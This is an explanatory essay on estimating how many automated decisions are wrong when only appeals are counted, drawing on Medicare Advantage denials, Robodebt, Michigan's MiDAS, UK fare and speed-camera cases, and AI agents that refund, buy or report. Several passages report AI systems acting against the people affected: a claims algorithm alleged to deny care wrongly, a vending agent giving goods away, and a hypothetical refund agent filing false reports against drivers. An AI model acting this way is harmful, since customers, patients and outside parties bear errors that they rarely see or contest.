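HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests for patients leaving hospital to stay in a skilled nursing facility, which offers short-term nursing and therapy. In June 2024, the 19 insurers covered refused 12% of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

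The error rate was therefore at least 17%, a much better-founded statement than "95% of refusals were wrong". A companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) puts the appeal rates for all three side by side, which is enough to calculate the limits:

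| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |

Nursing facilities have a far higher overturn rate than the other two types of care, but the lowest possible error rates are much closer together. The order reverses when wrongful refusals are measured as a share of everyone who requested care. At least 8.4% of people who requested a long-term care hospital were wrongly refused, compared with at least 2.1% for a nursing facility, because insurers refuse a much larger share of the hospital requests.

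*Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed 99.7% of them. Across all insurers, 2,313 of 2,445 appeals ended in reversal. The high rate is not limited to UnitedHealth, since the other 18 insurers together reversed about 91%.

Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided in-house, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. The 97% covers only refusals that patients appealed. In *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that naviHealth uses an algorithm and mistakenly treats the 97% as a measure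 of how often such tools are wrong. If patients appealed naviHealth's refusals at the general rate of 18%, its error rate was anywhere from 17% to more than 99%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth takes the same approach with less data. It alleges that the company refused care using naviHealth's nH Predict, an AI model it knew had "a 90% error rate", and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The trade site distilINFO explains that the 90% is the share of appealed refusals that the insurer reversed. If both numbers are right, the error rate across all refusals is between 0.18% and 99.98%. The court has not ruled on the allegation, but Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports that it has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents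 about the algorithm. Those documents could reveal much more about the model than its appeal record does.

Insurers reply that a reversal need not mean a mistake. Their trade association told Connole (2026) that the inspectors gave no reasons for the refusals and that doctors' offices often supply missing documents on appeal (*OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). KFF suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect the quality ratings that the government publishes for their plans. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the independent body hears the case, and a ruling against the insurer would lower its plan's rating.

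If a third of the nursing-facility reversals happened for such reasons and not because the refusal was wrong, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 17% to 11%. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted by Connole, wants insurers to state a reason for each reversal, which would let a regulator subtract the actual number of these cases. The regulator would still have no information about the 82% of refusals that nobody appealed. The inspectors plan to read a sample of case files next, which could provide that information.

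### When only the overturn rate is public

Since March 2026, federal rules have required insurers to post the share of prior authorization requests they approve, refuse and approve after appeal, but not the number of appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% among private insurers that run Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% on the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

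Without the contest rate, these figures put no useful limit on the error rate. An insurer with an overturn rate of 67% might have reversed two of three contested refusals or two million of three million. The three markets are also not directly comparable, because only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld refusals to an independent body. HHS OIG has suggested that this makes Medicare Advantage insurers review appeals more carefully.

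The fall from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 may be an artefact too. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of members, not the number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One reverses 810 of 900 appeals (90%) and the other 40 of 100 (40%). Together they reverse 85% of appeals, but the average weighted by membership is 65%.

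CMS now says it expects insurers to publish the underlying counts, and it has proposed a rule that would require them to do so. Some members of Congress also want to penalise insurers whose refusals fail on appeal too often. Such a penalty could lead insurers to refuse fewer valid requests or, as in the economic model, merely to make their mistakes on people who never object instead.

### Drawing an audit from the silent cases

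Reviewers have already looked at the contested decisions, so an auditor gets more out of each file by drawing only from the others. If *u* is the share of uncontested decisions that the auditor finds wrong, then

error rate = *kr* + (1 − *k*)*u*.

Suppose auditors had drawn 400 of the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 and found 32 of them wrong, or 8%. The total error rate would be 9.3% + 0.885 × 8% = 16.4%, give or take about 2.4 points. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a very large insurer needs to sample about as many refusals as a medium-sized one.

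However, an auditor who wants an equally precise estimate for each of ten regions needs a separate sample from each, or 4,000 files in total. The 2019 inspectors took 120 refusals from the nine smallest insurers, which had issued about 2,500, and only 50 from the two largest, which had issued about 5,200. They gave the large insurers' files more weight in the overall estimate. They found too few wrongful refusals to estimate how common each cause was.

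Rare errors are even harder to estimate. If an auditor reads 300 decisions and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100,000 wrong decisions in a system that makes ten million. Auditors also make mistakes. If 1% of decisions are wrong, and auditors catch 90% of those but wrongly fault 2% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true one. Most of these false alarms can be removed by having a second reader check every decision the first one faults, as the inspectors did with their panel.

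An audit can also let an authority estimate its later errors from its ordinary records of contests. If the audit shows that one in five wronged people contests, an authority that corrects 300 errors through contests next month can estimate that it made about 1,500. This method works only while the share of wronged people who contest stays the same. If a new chatbot doubles that share to two in five, the same 1,500 errors will produce 600 corrections, and multiplying by five will give an estimate of 3,000.

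Where reading files is too expensive, an authority can help a random group of people to object, as the researchers did with homeowners in Dallas. Suppose insurers sent a completed appeal form to a randomly chosen half of all refused patients, and in that half appeals rose from 11.5% to 20% of refusals and successful appeals from 9.3% to 14.3%. About 59% of the extra appeals would have succeeded, so most of the people persuaded by the form would have had a good case. The possible range for the error rate would narrow from 9.3–97.8% to 14.3–94.3%. The trial is cheap and corrects some errors, but it doesn't measure the error rate among people who ignore even a completed form.

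### Duplicate reports

Cities have a similar problem with potholes and fallen trees, which they mostly hear about from residents. A street with no reports may be in good condition, or its residents may not report problems. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu and Garg (2022) use only the reports themselves to estimate how readily people report problems. Cities commonly log when several people report the same problem. The first report tells the city that the problem exists, so the speed at which further reports arrive shows how likely people in that place are to report a real problem.

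As a simplified example, suppose two districts each have 100 reported potholes that go unrepaired for two weeks after the first call. Residents of the first district make 200 further calls about them, or one per pothole per week. Residents of the second make 50, or one per pothole every four weeks. Suppose also that a road crew finds any pothole after four weeks even if nobody calls. If calls arrive at random at these rates, the chance that nobody calls in that time is about 2% in the first district and 37% in the second. The estimated total, including unreported potholes, is then about 102 in the first district and 158 in the second.

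The method assumes that people keep calling at the same rate after someone has already called. A resident who sees online that the city already knows about a pothole has less reason to call, which would make the district's residents seem less likely to report problems than they are.

A single wrongful refusal seldom leads to duplicate complaints, because usually only the affected person can object, but a faulty rule or software bug can lead to them because it affects many people. Suppose a company traces each successful complaint to its cause and finds 60 faults that one customer complained about and 30 that two customers complained about. If complaints arrive at random and at the same rate for every fault, the number of faults that nobody complained about is about 60² / (2 × 30) = 60. If some faults affect people who rarely complain, the real number is higher. The company also has to know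 which complaints share a cause, and many complaint files don't record that.

### Groups that object more than expected

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether individual reports can reveal that a system harms one group more than others. Their test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who deals with the system. It runs as the reports come in, so it can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also allows for the alarms that will occur by chance when many groups are tested at once.

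Inferring that a group suffers more harm because it files more reports requires an assumption about how readily people report. Dai and colleagues define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as the number of its reports divided by the number of harms it suffers. If the group's share of the reports is at least *β* times its share of the population, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, then its rate of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the population average.

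For instance, if rural customers make up 20% of a lender's applicants and 35% of its complainants, *β* is 1.75. If they complain at most 25% more readily than other people about the same number of wrongful refusals, *b* is 1.25, and wrongful refusals are at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as common among rural applicants as among applicants in general. If they might complain 75% more readily, that minimum falls to 1, and the complaints are no evidence of unequal treatment.

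With more assumptions, one can calculate an error rate from the reports. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a group reports 1.5 times as often as the average person. If members who suffered no harm report at the average rate and members who suffered harm report at twice that rate, then half of the group must have suffered harm, because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. This is the contest-rate equation from the economic model applied to one group, and in practice the two reporting rates are again unknown.

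Dai and colleagues tried the test on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where earlier research had already identified the groups that suffered more harm. The test found those groups with a fraction of the data used in that research. This is encouraging when the harmed group reports at a normal rate, but a group that suffers more harm and reports less may never trigger an alarm.

It can even point to the wrong group. In the earlier example, two groups of 1,000 people each received 100 wrong charges, but only the group that could contest for £60 did so. That group included half of the people but made all of the contests, so *β* is 2. An analyst who assumed that *b* was 1.25 would conclude that the software wronged this group at least 1.6 times as often as the average. In fact the error rates were equal, and *b* was 2. The analyst could have found this out by auditing a few hundred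 uncontested charges in each group, which would have turned up the 100 wrong charges in the group that never objected.

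## Large-scale errors that objections did not stop

Courts, auditors and official inquiries sometimes establish how many decisions of a certain kind were wrong, and anyone can then compare the record of objections with the known errors. Some of the decisions below were wrong because people owed nothing, and others because the authority used the wrong law or court procedure against people who may well have broken a rule.

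### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people the government suspected of having been overpaid welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department used to pick the roughly 20,000 files a year that looked most like overpayments. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to give more detail. From 2015 the department could raise a debt from the tax figures even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed them.

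Those figures often covered a whole year, but benefits depend on income in each fortnight. The software divided the year's pay equally among 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and correctly claimed benefits with no income in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. They could disprove this with payslips, if they still had them several years later.

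Robodebt sent more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. The Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews from early 2017 and about 247,000 before that. Some people never answered because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exclude people marked as vulnerable or give them more help, but it applied the markers inconsistently and they often lapsed.

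Others appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and usually won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because it relied on averaging. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. (A minister later gave the first number as 424.)

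The government eventually repaid about 430,000 debts, or about 790 for every tribunal ruling on averaging. The full contest rate was higher, because some people persuaded the department itself to change a debt. On the tribunal's record alone, the error rate could have been anywhere from 0.1% to almost 100%. The true figure was at the top of that range, because the method was unlawful. Some recipients had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not establish by how much, and the government reduced every debt based on it to zero.

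On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, explained in a ruling why the method was unlawful. It was the first of five such rulings. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a transcript of a minister's remarks, the government could then either appeal, if it thought the tribunal was wrong, or change the policy, if it thought the tribunal was right. It did neither. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, whereas the tribunal's first-level decisions were not made public. The department applied each ruling to the person who had won it and kept using the method.

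Losing these cases cost the government very little. The debts it later refunded averaged about A$1,700, so cancelling 431 of them would have meant giving up roughly A$720,000, about a thousandth of the A$720 million or more that it refunded in total.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped using income averaging as the sole basis for a debt. Two court cases run by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, forced the government to act. In the first, the department recalculated the recipient's debt to zero before the court could rule on the method. The second reached the Federal Court in November 2019, and the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for the debt. A class action followed, which the government settled in 2020.

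### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system sometimes made a similar mistake, spreading a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so that people seemed to have worked in weeks when they claimed unemployment benefit. It then sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding a job. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud and have to repay the disputed benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. They had 30 days to appeal.

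Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 fraud findings between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-checked some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called for a review of the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the next batch of about 28,000 cases. By then, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had finished that year.

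The two percentages differ so much partly because the first batch consisted of findings made without any official's involvement. The 85% that Huq quotes comes from the final count of fully automated findings. So even a proper re-check of files from only one part of the system gives a misleading error rate for the whole.

The reviews established MiDAS's error rate but did not count appeals, so the share of findings that people contested is unknown. Lawyers at a University of Michigan clinic won cases for people who appealed, but each win cancelled only one finding. Pressure to re-check whole batches came from a 2015 federal lawsuit supported by the United Auto Workers union and from the state's own auditor. According to Bridge Michigan, the state agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017 and later gave Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which its designers had built to run without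 human oversight.

### The wrong procedure and the wrong law

Several train companies unlawfully prosecuted about 74,000 English rail passengers through the single justice procedure, the same paper-only process that can convict a speeding driver who does not reply. The companies could use it for breaches of railway byelaws, but not for offences under the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, as they did in these cases. The fault had nothing to do with whether the passengers had a ticket.

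Every one of these prosecutions was therefore invalid from the start, but passengers had little chance of noticing. Those who had travelled without a ticket knew the facts and had no reason to dispute them. Passengers with a ticket could plead not guilty, and *Fare evasion cases quashed* (Peters, 2024) explains that their cases then left the fast track for a full hearing. That hearing would be about the ticket, so the misuse of the fast track went unexamined.

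In economic models of appeals, the affected party knows something the decider does not. Here the useful knowledge was a point of criminal procedure, and the people most likely to have it were the prosecutors, the magistrates and the magistrates' legal advisers, who let tens of thousands of cases through. The Magistrates' Association (2024) said afterwards that the train companies had serious questions to answer, but the courts did too.

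Journalists at the Evening Standard exposed the practice, as The Independent acknowledges. Northern and Greater Anglia then admitted using the wrong procedure in at least 35,000 cases. Paul Goldspring, the chief magistrate, took six of the prosecutions as test cases and in August 2024 declared them a "nullity", meaning the law treats them as if they had never happened. The Law Gazette reports that he said passengers should get back their fines and costs.

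Rail Express' *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped* describes a two-minute hearing in which the court annulled 28,631 prosecutions brought by Northern between August 2020 and May 2024, and 41 brought by TransPennine Express. A separate ten-minute hearing for each case would have taken almost 4,800 hours in total. The last 500 or so cases were quashed in January 2025, according to Heart's *Hundreds of train fare evasion cases quashed after unlawful prosecutions* (2025).

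In 2020, people were prosecuted under the wrong coronavirus law because police officers confused two laws. The Coronavirus Act gave police powers over people who might be infectious, while separate regulations covered leaving home and meeting others. One woman was fined £660 after her arrest at Newcastle station, and the authorities admitted the mistake only after lawyers and reporters questioned it. The Crown Prosecution Service then decided to check every charge under either law, whether or not the defendant had objected.

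Its first results, in May 2020, covered 231 charges. All 44 under the Act were wrong, as were 12 of the 187 under the regulations. Some of the 44 had already ended in convictions. Because the prosecutors read every file, including those of people who had not objected, they found the problem within weeks. They kept publishing results, and for at least the next year every charge they reviewed under the Act was wrong. Prosecutors could withdraw the wrong charges, but they did not control the officers who kept bringing them.

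Charges were also a small part of the enforcement. Police in England and Wales issued roughly 120,000 fixed penalties under the coronavirus rules. People who thought theirs was wrong had no formal appeal and could only refuse to pay and risk prosecution. The prosecutors' review did not cover penalties that people had paid. The error rate among charges does not show the rate among paid penalties, because the charges mostly concerned people who had refused to pay, ignored the notice or never received it. In April 2021 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a review of every penalty and a proper way to challenge them.

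### The speed cameras

In December 2025 the British government announced that some motorway cameras had been recording drivers as speeding when they were not. The cameras enforce variable limits, which change with the traffic. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) gives the example of a limit that rises from 40 to 50 miles per hour. The driver sees the new sign and speeds up to 50, but the camera briefly still applies the old limit and records an offence.

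Lightwood's ministerial statement of 16 December, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, reports about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021 out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or about one in 2,300. The number of drivers wrongly penalised is smaller, because the police do not act on every activation. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) counts 154 affected cameras, on a tenth of England's network of motorways and major A-roads. The cameras' upgrade began in 2019, so the true number of wrong activations may be higher.

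Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction* traces the discovery to one driver's objection, which Avon and Somerset Police raised in January 2025 with National Highways, the government company that runs the affected roads. The company at first thought the problem was confined to one site on the M5. It told the Department for Transport in September and reported a national fault on 13 October. On 17 October it told the supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police. At the average rate, the cameras would have produced another 400 to 500 wrong activations between January and that date.

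Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the department, reviewed the handling of the fault. She identified ten missed opportunities in her report, which the government published in November 2026. Ames (2026), in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes her findings, including "Incorrect assumptions about the cause and scale" and "Voices not heard". Ames is a severe critic of National Highways, but the quoted words are Westall's.

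Drivers had complained about variable-limit cameras earlier. In November 2022 several people used a public reporting site run by National Highways (2022) to complain about a camera on the M4. One had received a notice for breaking a 40 mph limit where they believed the limit was 60. The company replied that there was no camera at the location marked on the map. Nothing shows that these drivers had met the same fault, but several complaints about one camera within a few days were worth checking, and the company treated them as a question about the camera's location.

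Once the authorities accepted that the fault was national, police chiefs told forces to cancel pending cases from these cameras, whether or not the fault had affected them. Over 36,000 drivers had speed awareness courses cancelled, at least 13 for every wrong activation, and most of these drivers had presumably been speeding. Cancelling all the cases was probably fairer than asking each driver to prove a delay of a few seconds.

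The government promised to refund fines and remove points, but drivers still have to claim for other losses themselves. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2026), the transport minister Lord Hendy said that people who lost their licences should send National Highways evidence of their losses. Someone who lost a job as well as a licence must therefore make a second claim, against the company whose cameras were at fault.

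*Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that in October 2026 ministers still could not say when the wider fix would be in place. In November, tests revealed a possible further fault from the same upgrade, and the Home Office withdrew the legal approval the cameras need to produce evidence.

### From one correction to a repair

| Case | How long the fault lasted | Objections on record | Share found wrong | What exposed it |
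|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | 545 tribunal rulings on averaging | All debts based on averaging | Legal aid test cases |
| MiDAS | Late 2013 to mid-2015 | Not counted in the state's reviews | About 85% of fully automated findings | Lawsuit, state auditor |
| Rail fares | Nearly four years at Northern | Unknown | All, because of the procedure | Journalists, then six test cases |
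| Coronavirus Act charges | Over a year | Unknown | All those reviewed | Lawyers and journalists, then a check of every file |
| Speed cameras | At least four years | One challenge led to the discovery | Under 0.05% | A driver's challenge, which the police passed on |

Robodebt is the only one of the five cases with a usable count of objections. In all five, a successful objection could cancel one decision while the rule or software behind it went on producing others. To correct the rule or software, somebody has to sort successful objections by cause, somebody outside the organisation has to see the results, and somebody has to be obliged to act on them.

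Sorting successful appeals by the cause of the error matters more than counting them. An office's overturn rate is weak evidence about the people who did not appeal. But if one ruling holds that annual income cannot prove what a person earned in a given fortnight, its reasoning applies to every debt calculated that way, however few people appealed. Carney's first ruling therefore gave the department all the information it needed, while a tribunal decision that a particular payslip was genuine would have given it almost no information about other debts.

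If first-level rulings are private, the next recipient's lawyer can't use that reasoning and has to build the argument from scratch, and a journalist has only individual complaints to report. The royal commission recommended publishing such decisions and asked the department to set up a way of spotting those with wider consequences. The government counts 56 recommendations and has accepted all of them, in full or in principle. A stricter rule would give an authority a fixed time after losing such a case either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone. Under a 60-day limit, the Australian department would have had until the end of May to respond to its March 2017 defeat, either by defending averaging in public on appeal or by dropping it.

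An authority with no obligation to correct an error for everyone has a financial incentive to refund only the people who object. If it collects £500 from each of 10,000 wrong bills and 1% of people contest and win, it keeps £4.95 million. If it repaired the software, it would lose that money and also pay for the repair. The incentive changes only if a court can order refunds for everyone affected or a regulator can fine the authority for the practice, as the Dutch regulator fined Uber after a collective complaint by drivers.

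The same pattern appears in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems. In Arkansas, which used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people, officials adjusted individual plaintiffs' hours while resisting a wider audit. Idaho called its formula for Medicaid care budgets a trade secret. The people affected argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and by 2017 they had won a court order to replace the formula. The state had still not fully complied when the study appeared, fourteen years into the dispute. Pi and colleagues conclude that a clear link between the harm and a responsible body matters most at the start of a dispute, and the power to enforce matters most after a win.

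The cases are well-documented disputes, mostly ones that had reached the news or the courts. They can show how organisations respond under pressure, but not how often an organisation quietly fixes a fault after a few complaints. Such fixes would rarely leave a public record, so organisations may handle complaints somewhat better than these cases suggest.

### When objections worked faster

England's school-leaving grades in 2020 are the most promising counterexample. The pandemic prevented exams, so the regulator used an algorithm to adjust teachers' estimated grades, based partly on each school's past results. It lowered about 39% of A-level grades. The government defended the results, but four days after publishing them it replaced them with the teachers' grades.

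Students had advantages over welfare recipients. They all got their results on the same morning, many could compare their grade with what their teachers expected, and they knew hundreds of others in the same position. The government also had a replacement ready in the teachers' existing grades. Pi and colleagues describe three other disputes that ended within a year, including one over an algorithm that allocated Covid vaccines at Stanford, and find much the same combination of visible harm, an obvious culprit and an easy alternative.

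Formal appeals did little to bring about the reversal. The students protested, and the government gave way before exam boards could have decided many individual cases. If the algorithm's results had gone out privately over three years, to people who had left school and were ashamed of them, the same 39% might have produced a few hundred successful appeals.

The speed cameras are a better test, because one driver's formal challenge started the investigation. Part of the difference from Robodebt was that the police, who relied on the cameras' evidence but did not run them, treated the objection as a question about the equipment. A record of when the sign changed could also be checked against the camera's own record, so the answer did not depend on anyone's word. The cameras also needed official approval to be used lawfully, which gave the government a way to stop all of them.

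About one activation in 2,300 was wrong, so an auditor sampling at random would have had to check some 6,800 to have a 95% chance of finding even one error. One well-examined objection exposed the fault. Routine camera checks had missed it because, as Lord Hendy explained, it arose between two systems, the camera and the sign. Testing activations from the seconds after a limit changed would have required far fewer records, but someone would first have had to think of that test.

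Grouping objections can reveal a fault that the overall contest rate hides. Suppose 1,000 cameras issue 1,000 penalties each, and 2% of correctly penalised drivers contest. One faulty camera gets 100 of its penalties wrong, and 30% of the wrongly penalised drivers contest. The national contest rate rises from 2% to 2.003%, which nobody would notice, but the faulty camera has 48 objections while the others have about 20 each. In a similar case in Ireland, two defective cameras led to more than 2,700 invalid speeding offences, according to Cunningham's (2026) report in *C&AG* on the state auditor's findings.

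That check would have missed the English fault, because the 2,650 wrong activations were spread over 154 cameras, or about 17 per camera in more than four years. Grouping the objections by how recently the speed limit had changed would have revealed the fault, if the authorities had recorded the time since the change and enough of the drivers had objected.

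## AI agents whose actions stand unless contested

The faulty speed cameras only recorded offences, and the police then decided which drivers to pursue. An AI agent can both judge a case and act on its judgment, by refusing a refund, spending money or cancelling a booking. Anyone who disagrees has to find out what it did and get somebody to reverse it.

How hard it is to contest an agent's action depends on the person's relation to the agent. The user gave the agent its instructions and can usually see a history of its actions. The person on the other side of the transaction sees only the result. An outsider, such as a colleague whose meeting the agent cancels, may not know that an agent was involved.

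### One refund agent, three affected parties

Suppose an online shop lets an agent decide 10,000 refund requests a month, each worth £40. The agent refuses 4,000 and grants 6,000. One refusal in ten is wrong, and one refund in twenty goes to a customer who had no right to it.

The shop wrongly refuses 400 customers. Suppose 80 of them contest, along with 72 of the 3,600 customers it correctly refused, and a member of staff reverses only the 80 wrong refusals. The contest rate is then 3.8% and the overturn rate 53%. The other 320 wrong refusals are silent errors, and the shop keeps £12,800 that it owes those customers. Some of them may still dispute the original payment with their bank.

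The shop is affected too. It pays 300 refunds, or £12,000, to customers who were not entitled to them, and none of those customers will object. The shop has to find these errors itself, with little help from its accounts. After the 80 corrections, it has paid 6,080 refunds when it should have paid 6,100. A manager who watched only the monthly total would think the agent almost perfect, although 620 decisions are still wrong.

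In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude stock the shelves and set the prices for a small vending business. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Customers had no reason to contest any of this. A shop that uses such an agent usually can't pass the loss on to the company that supplies the model. OpenAI's terms, for instance, make business customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

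The outsiders in this example are delivery drivers. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 refunds are for parcels the agent records as lost, but 100 of those parcels arrived. The agent reports every recorded loss to the delivery company, which counts it against the driver. The drivers never see the refunds or the reports, so they don't contest them.

| Affected party | Decisions against them | Wrong | Corrected after a contest | Silent errors |
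|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4,000 refusals | 400 | 80 | 320 |
| The shop | 6,000 refunds | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Drivers | 1,000 loss reports | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The 100 false loss reports come from the same decisions as 100 of the 300 wrong refunds. If the shop re-checked those refunds, it would find both kinds of error, but it has a reason to correct only the refunds, which cost it money.

European law gives these people limited help. Losing £40 probably doesn't affect a customer seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. A driver who loses work might have a better claim, because a court could treat the agent's loss reports like SCHUFA's credit scores. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

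### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can buy things. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy walking boots in size 40 for under £100, and it orders size 42 for £95. Nobody stole the card details, the boots arrived and they match the shop's description, so the usual grounds for a chargeback don't fit. If the shop doesn't accept returns, the shopper's complaint is against the agent's provider. But a chargeback takes money from the shop, which shipped what the agent ordered.

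In the United States, a shopper's grounds for disputing an agent's purchase also depend on whether the shopper used a credit or debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November. The law lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed, but this is difficult to apply when the agent made the agreement.

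For debit cards, federal rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised payment. The limit doesn't apply if the customer gave the card or login to another person who then overstepped, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this rule. If it does, the customer pays, as they would if a friend borrowed the card and overspent. If it is only a tool, the bank can argue that the customer made the payment, so the limit doesn't apply either. Card networks voluntarily protect cardholders beyond what the law requires, but that protection also concerns unauthorised payments, and newer payment methods outside the networks may not offer it.

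In September 2026, Mastercard launched a virtual card that people can give to an AI agent, with optional limits on how much it can spend and at which shops. It also built a record called Verifiable Intent, which stores who authorised the agent and what they authorised it to buy. Mastercard says purchases through its agent system carry the same protections as ordinary card purchases (Sataua, 2026, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*). But when Fortune asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorised purchase, Mastercard pointed to the record and did not name anyone.

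Such a record would still be useful, because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS notes. The boots would be an easy case if the bank could read "size 40". Many instructions are vaguer. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an article from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the example of a user who asks for a trip to Miami "under $700" and, in the same message, a carry-on bag. If the flights and hotel cost $690 and the hotel adds a $45 fee at check-in, even a perfect copy of the message won't settle whether the agent overspent.

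A New York enforcement attorney at the conference said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That seems sensible, because a provider can fix a fault for all its users, while a shopper can only watch their own account. But a shopper who regretted a purchase could blame the agent, so the provider would need a reliable record of the instructions. The provider would also pay only for errors that shoppers noticed and reported.

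ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, compared the policies of six companies, including Visa, OpenAI and PayPal, and found that purchases by agents fall under dispute terms written for human buyers. It also found that nobody has clearly divided liability between the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, told Payments Dive that "the rules here are not fully formed yet". In June 2026, Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether there was enough legal certainty about payments that agents get wrong, according to his office's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

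Muse avoids much of the problem by requiring the user to approve each purchase before the money moves, so the user doesn't have to contest it afterwards. Shoppers seem to want this. Sataua cites research commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which only 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. But someone who approved the size 42 boots without reading the order has a much weaker complaint than someone whose agent bought them without approval, and a user who gets 30 such requests a day will probably stop reading them.

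### Notice, records, reversal and speed

Developers publish much more about what their agents can do than about how to undo their agents' actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents (46 research papers, the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks) and counted how many clearly described each of several functions. Forty clearly described the agent's tools, and 37 clearly described records of its activity. Six clearly described a point at which the agent pauses before a consequential action, four a checker independent of the agent, and two recovery or rollback. One clearly described a way to contest an action, but it was a general design framework for contestable AI and did not describe an agent system.

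These counts measure documentation, and the systems themselves may have better safeguards. One person did all the coding, and the documents were chosen for their detail, so the sample isn't representative. Many research papers have no reason to describe a complaints procedure, but that explanation works less well for the 17 documents that were not research papers, none of which clearly described recovery. Another 38 documents dealt with recovery only partially, typically by mentioning rollback or human review without explaining when it happens or what it can undo.

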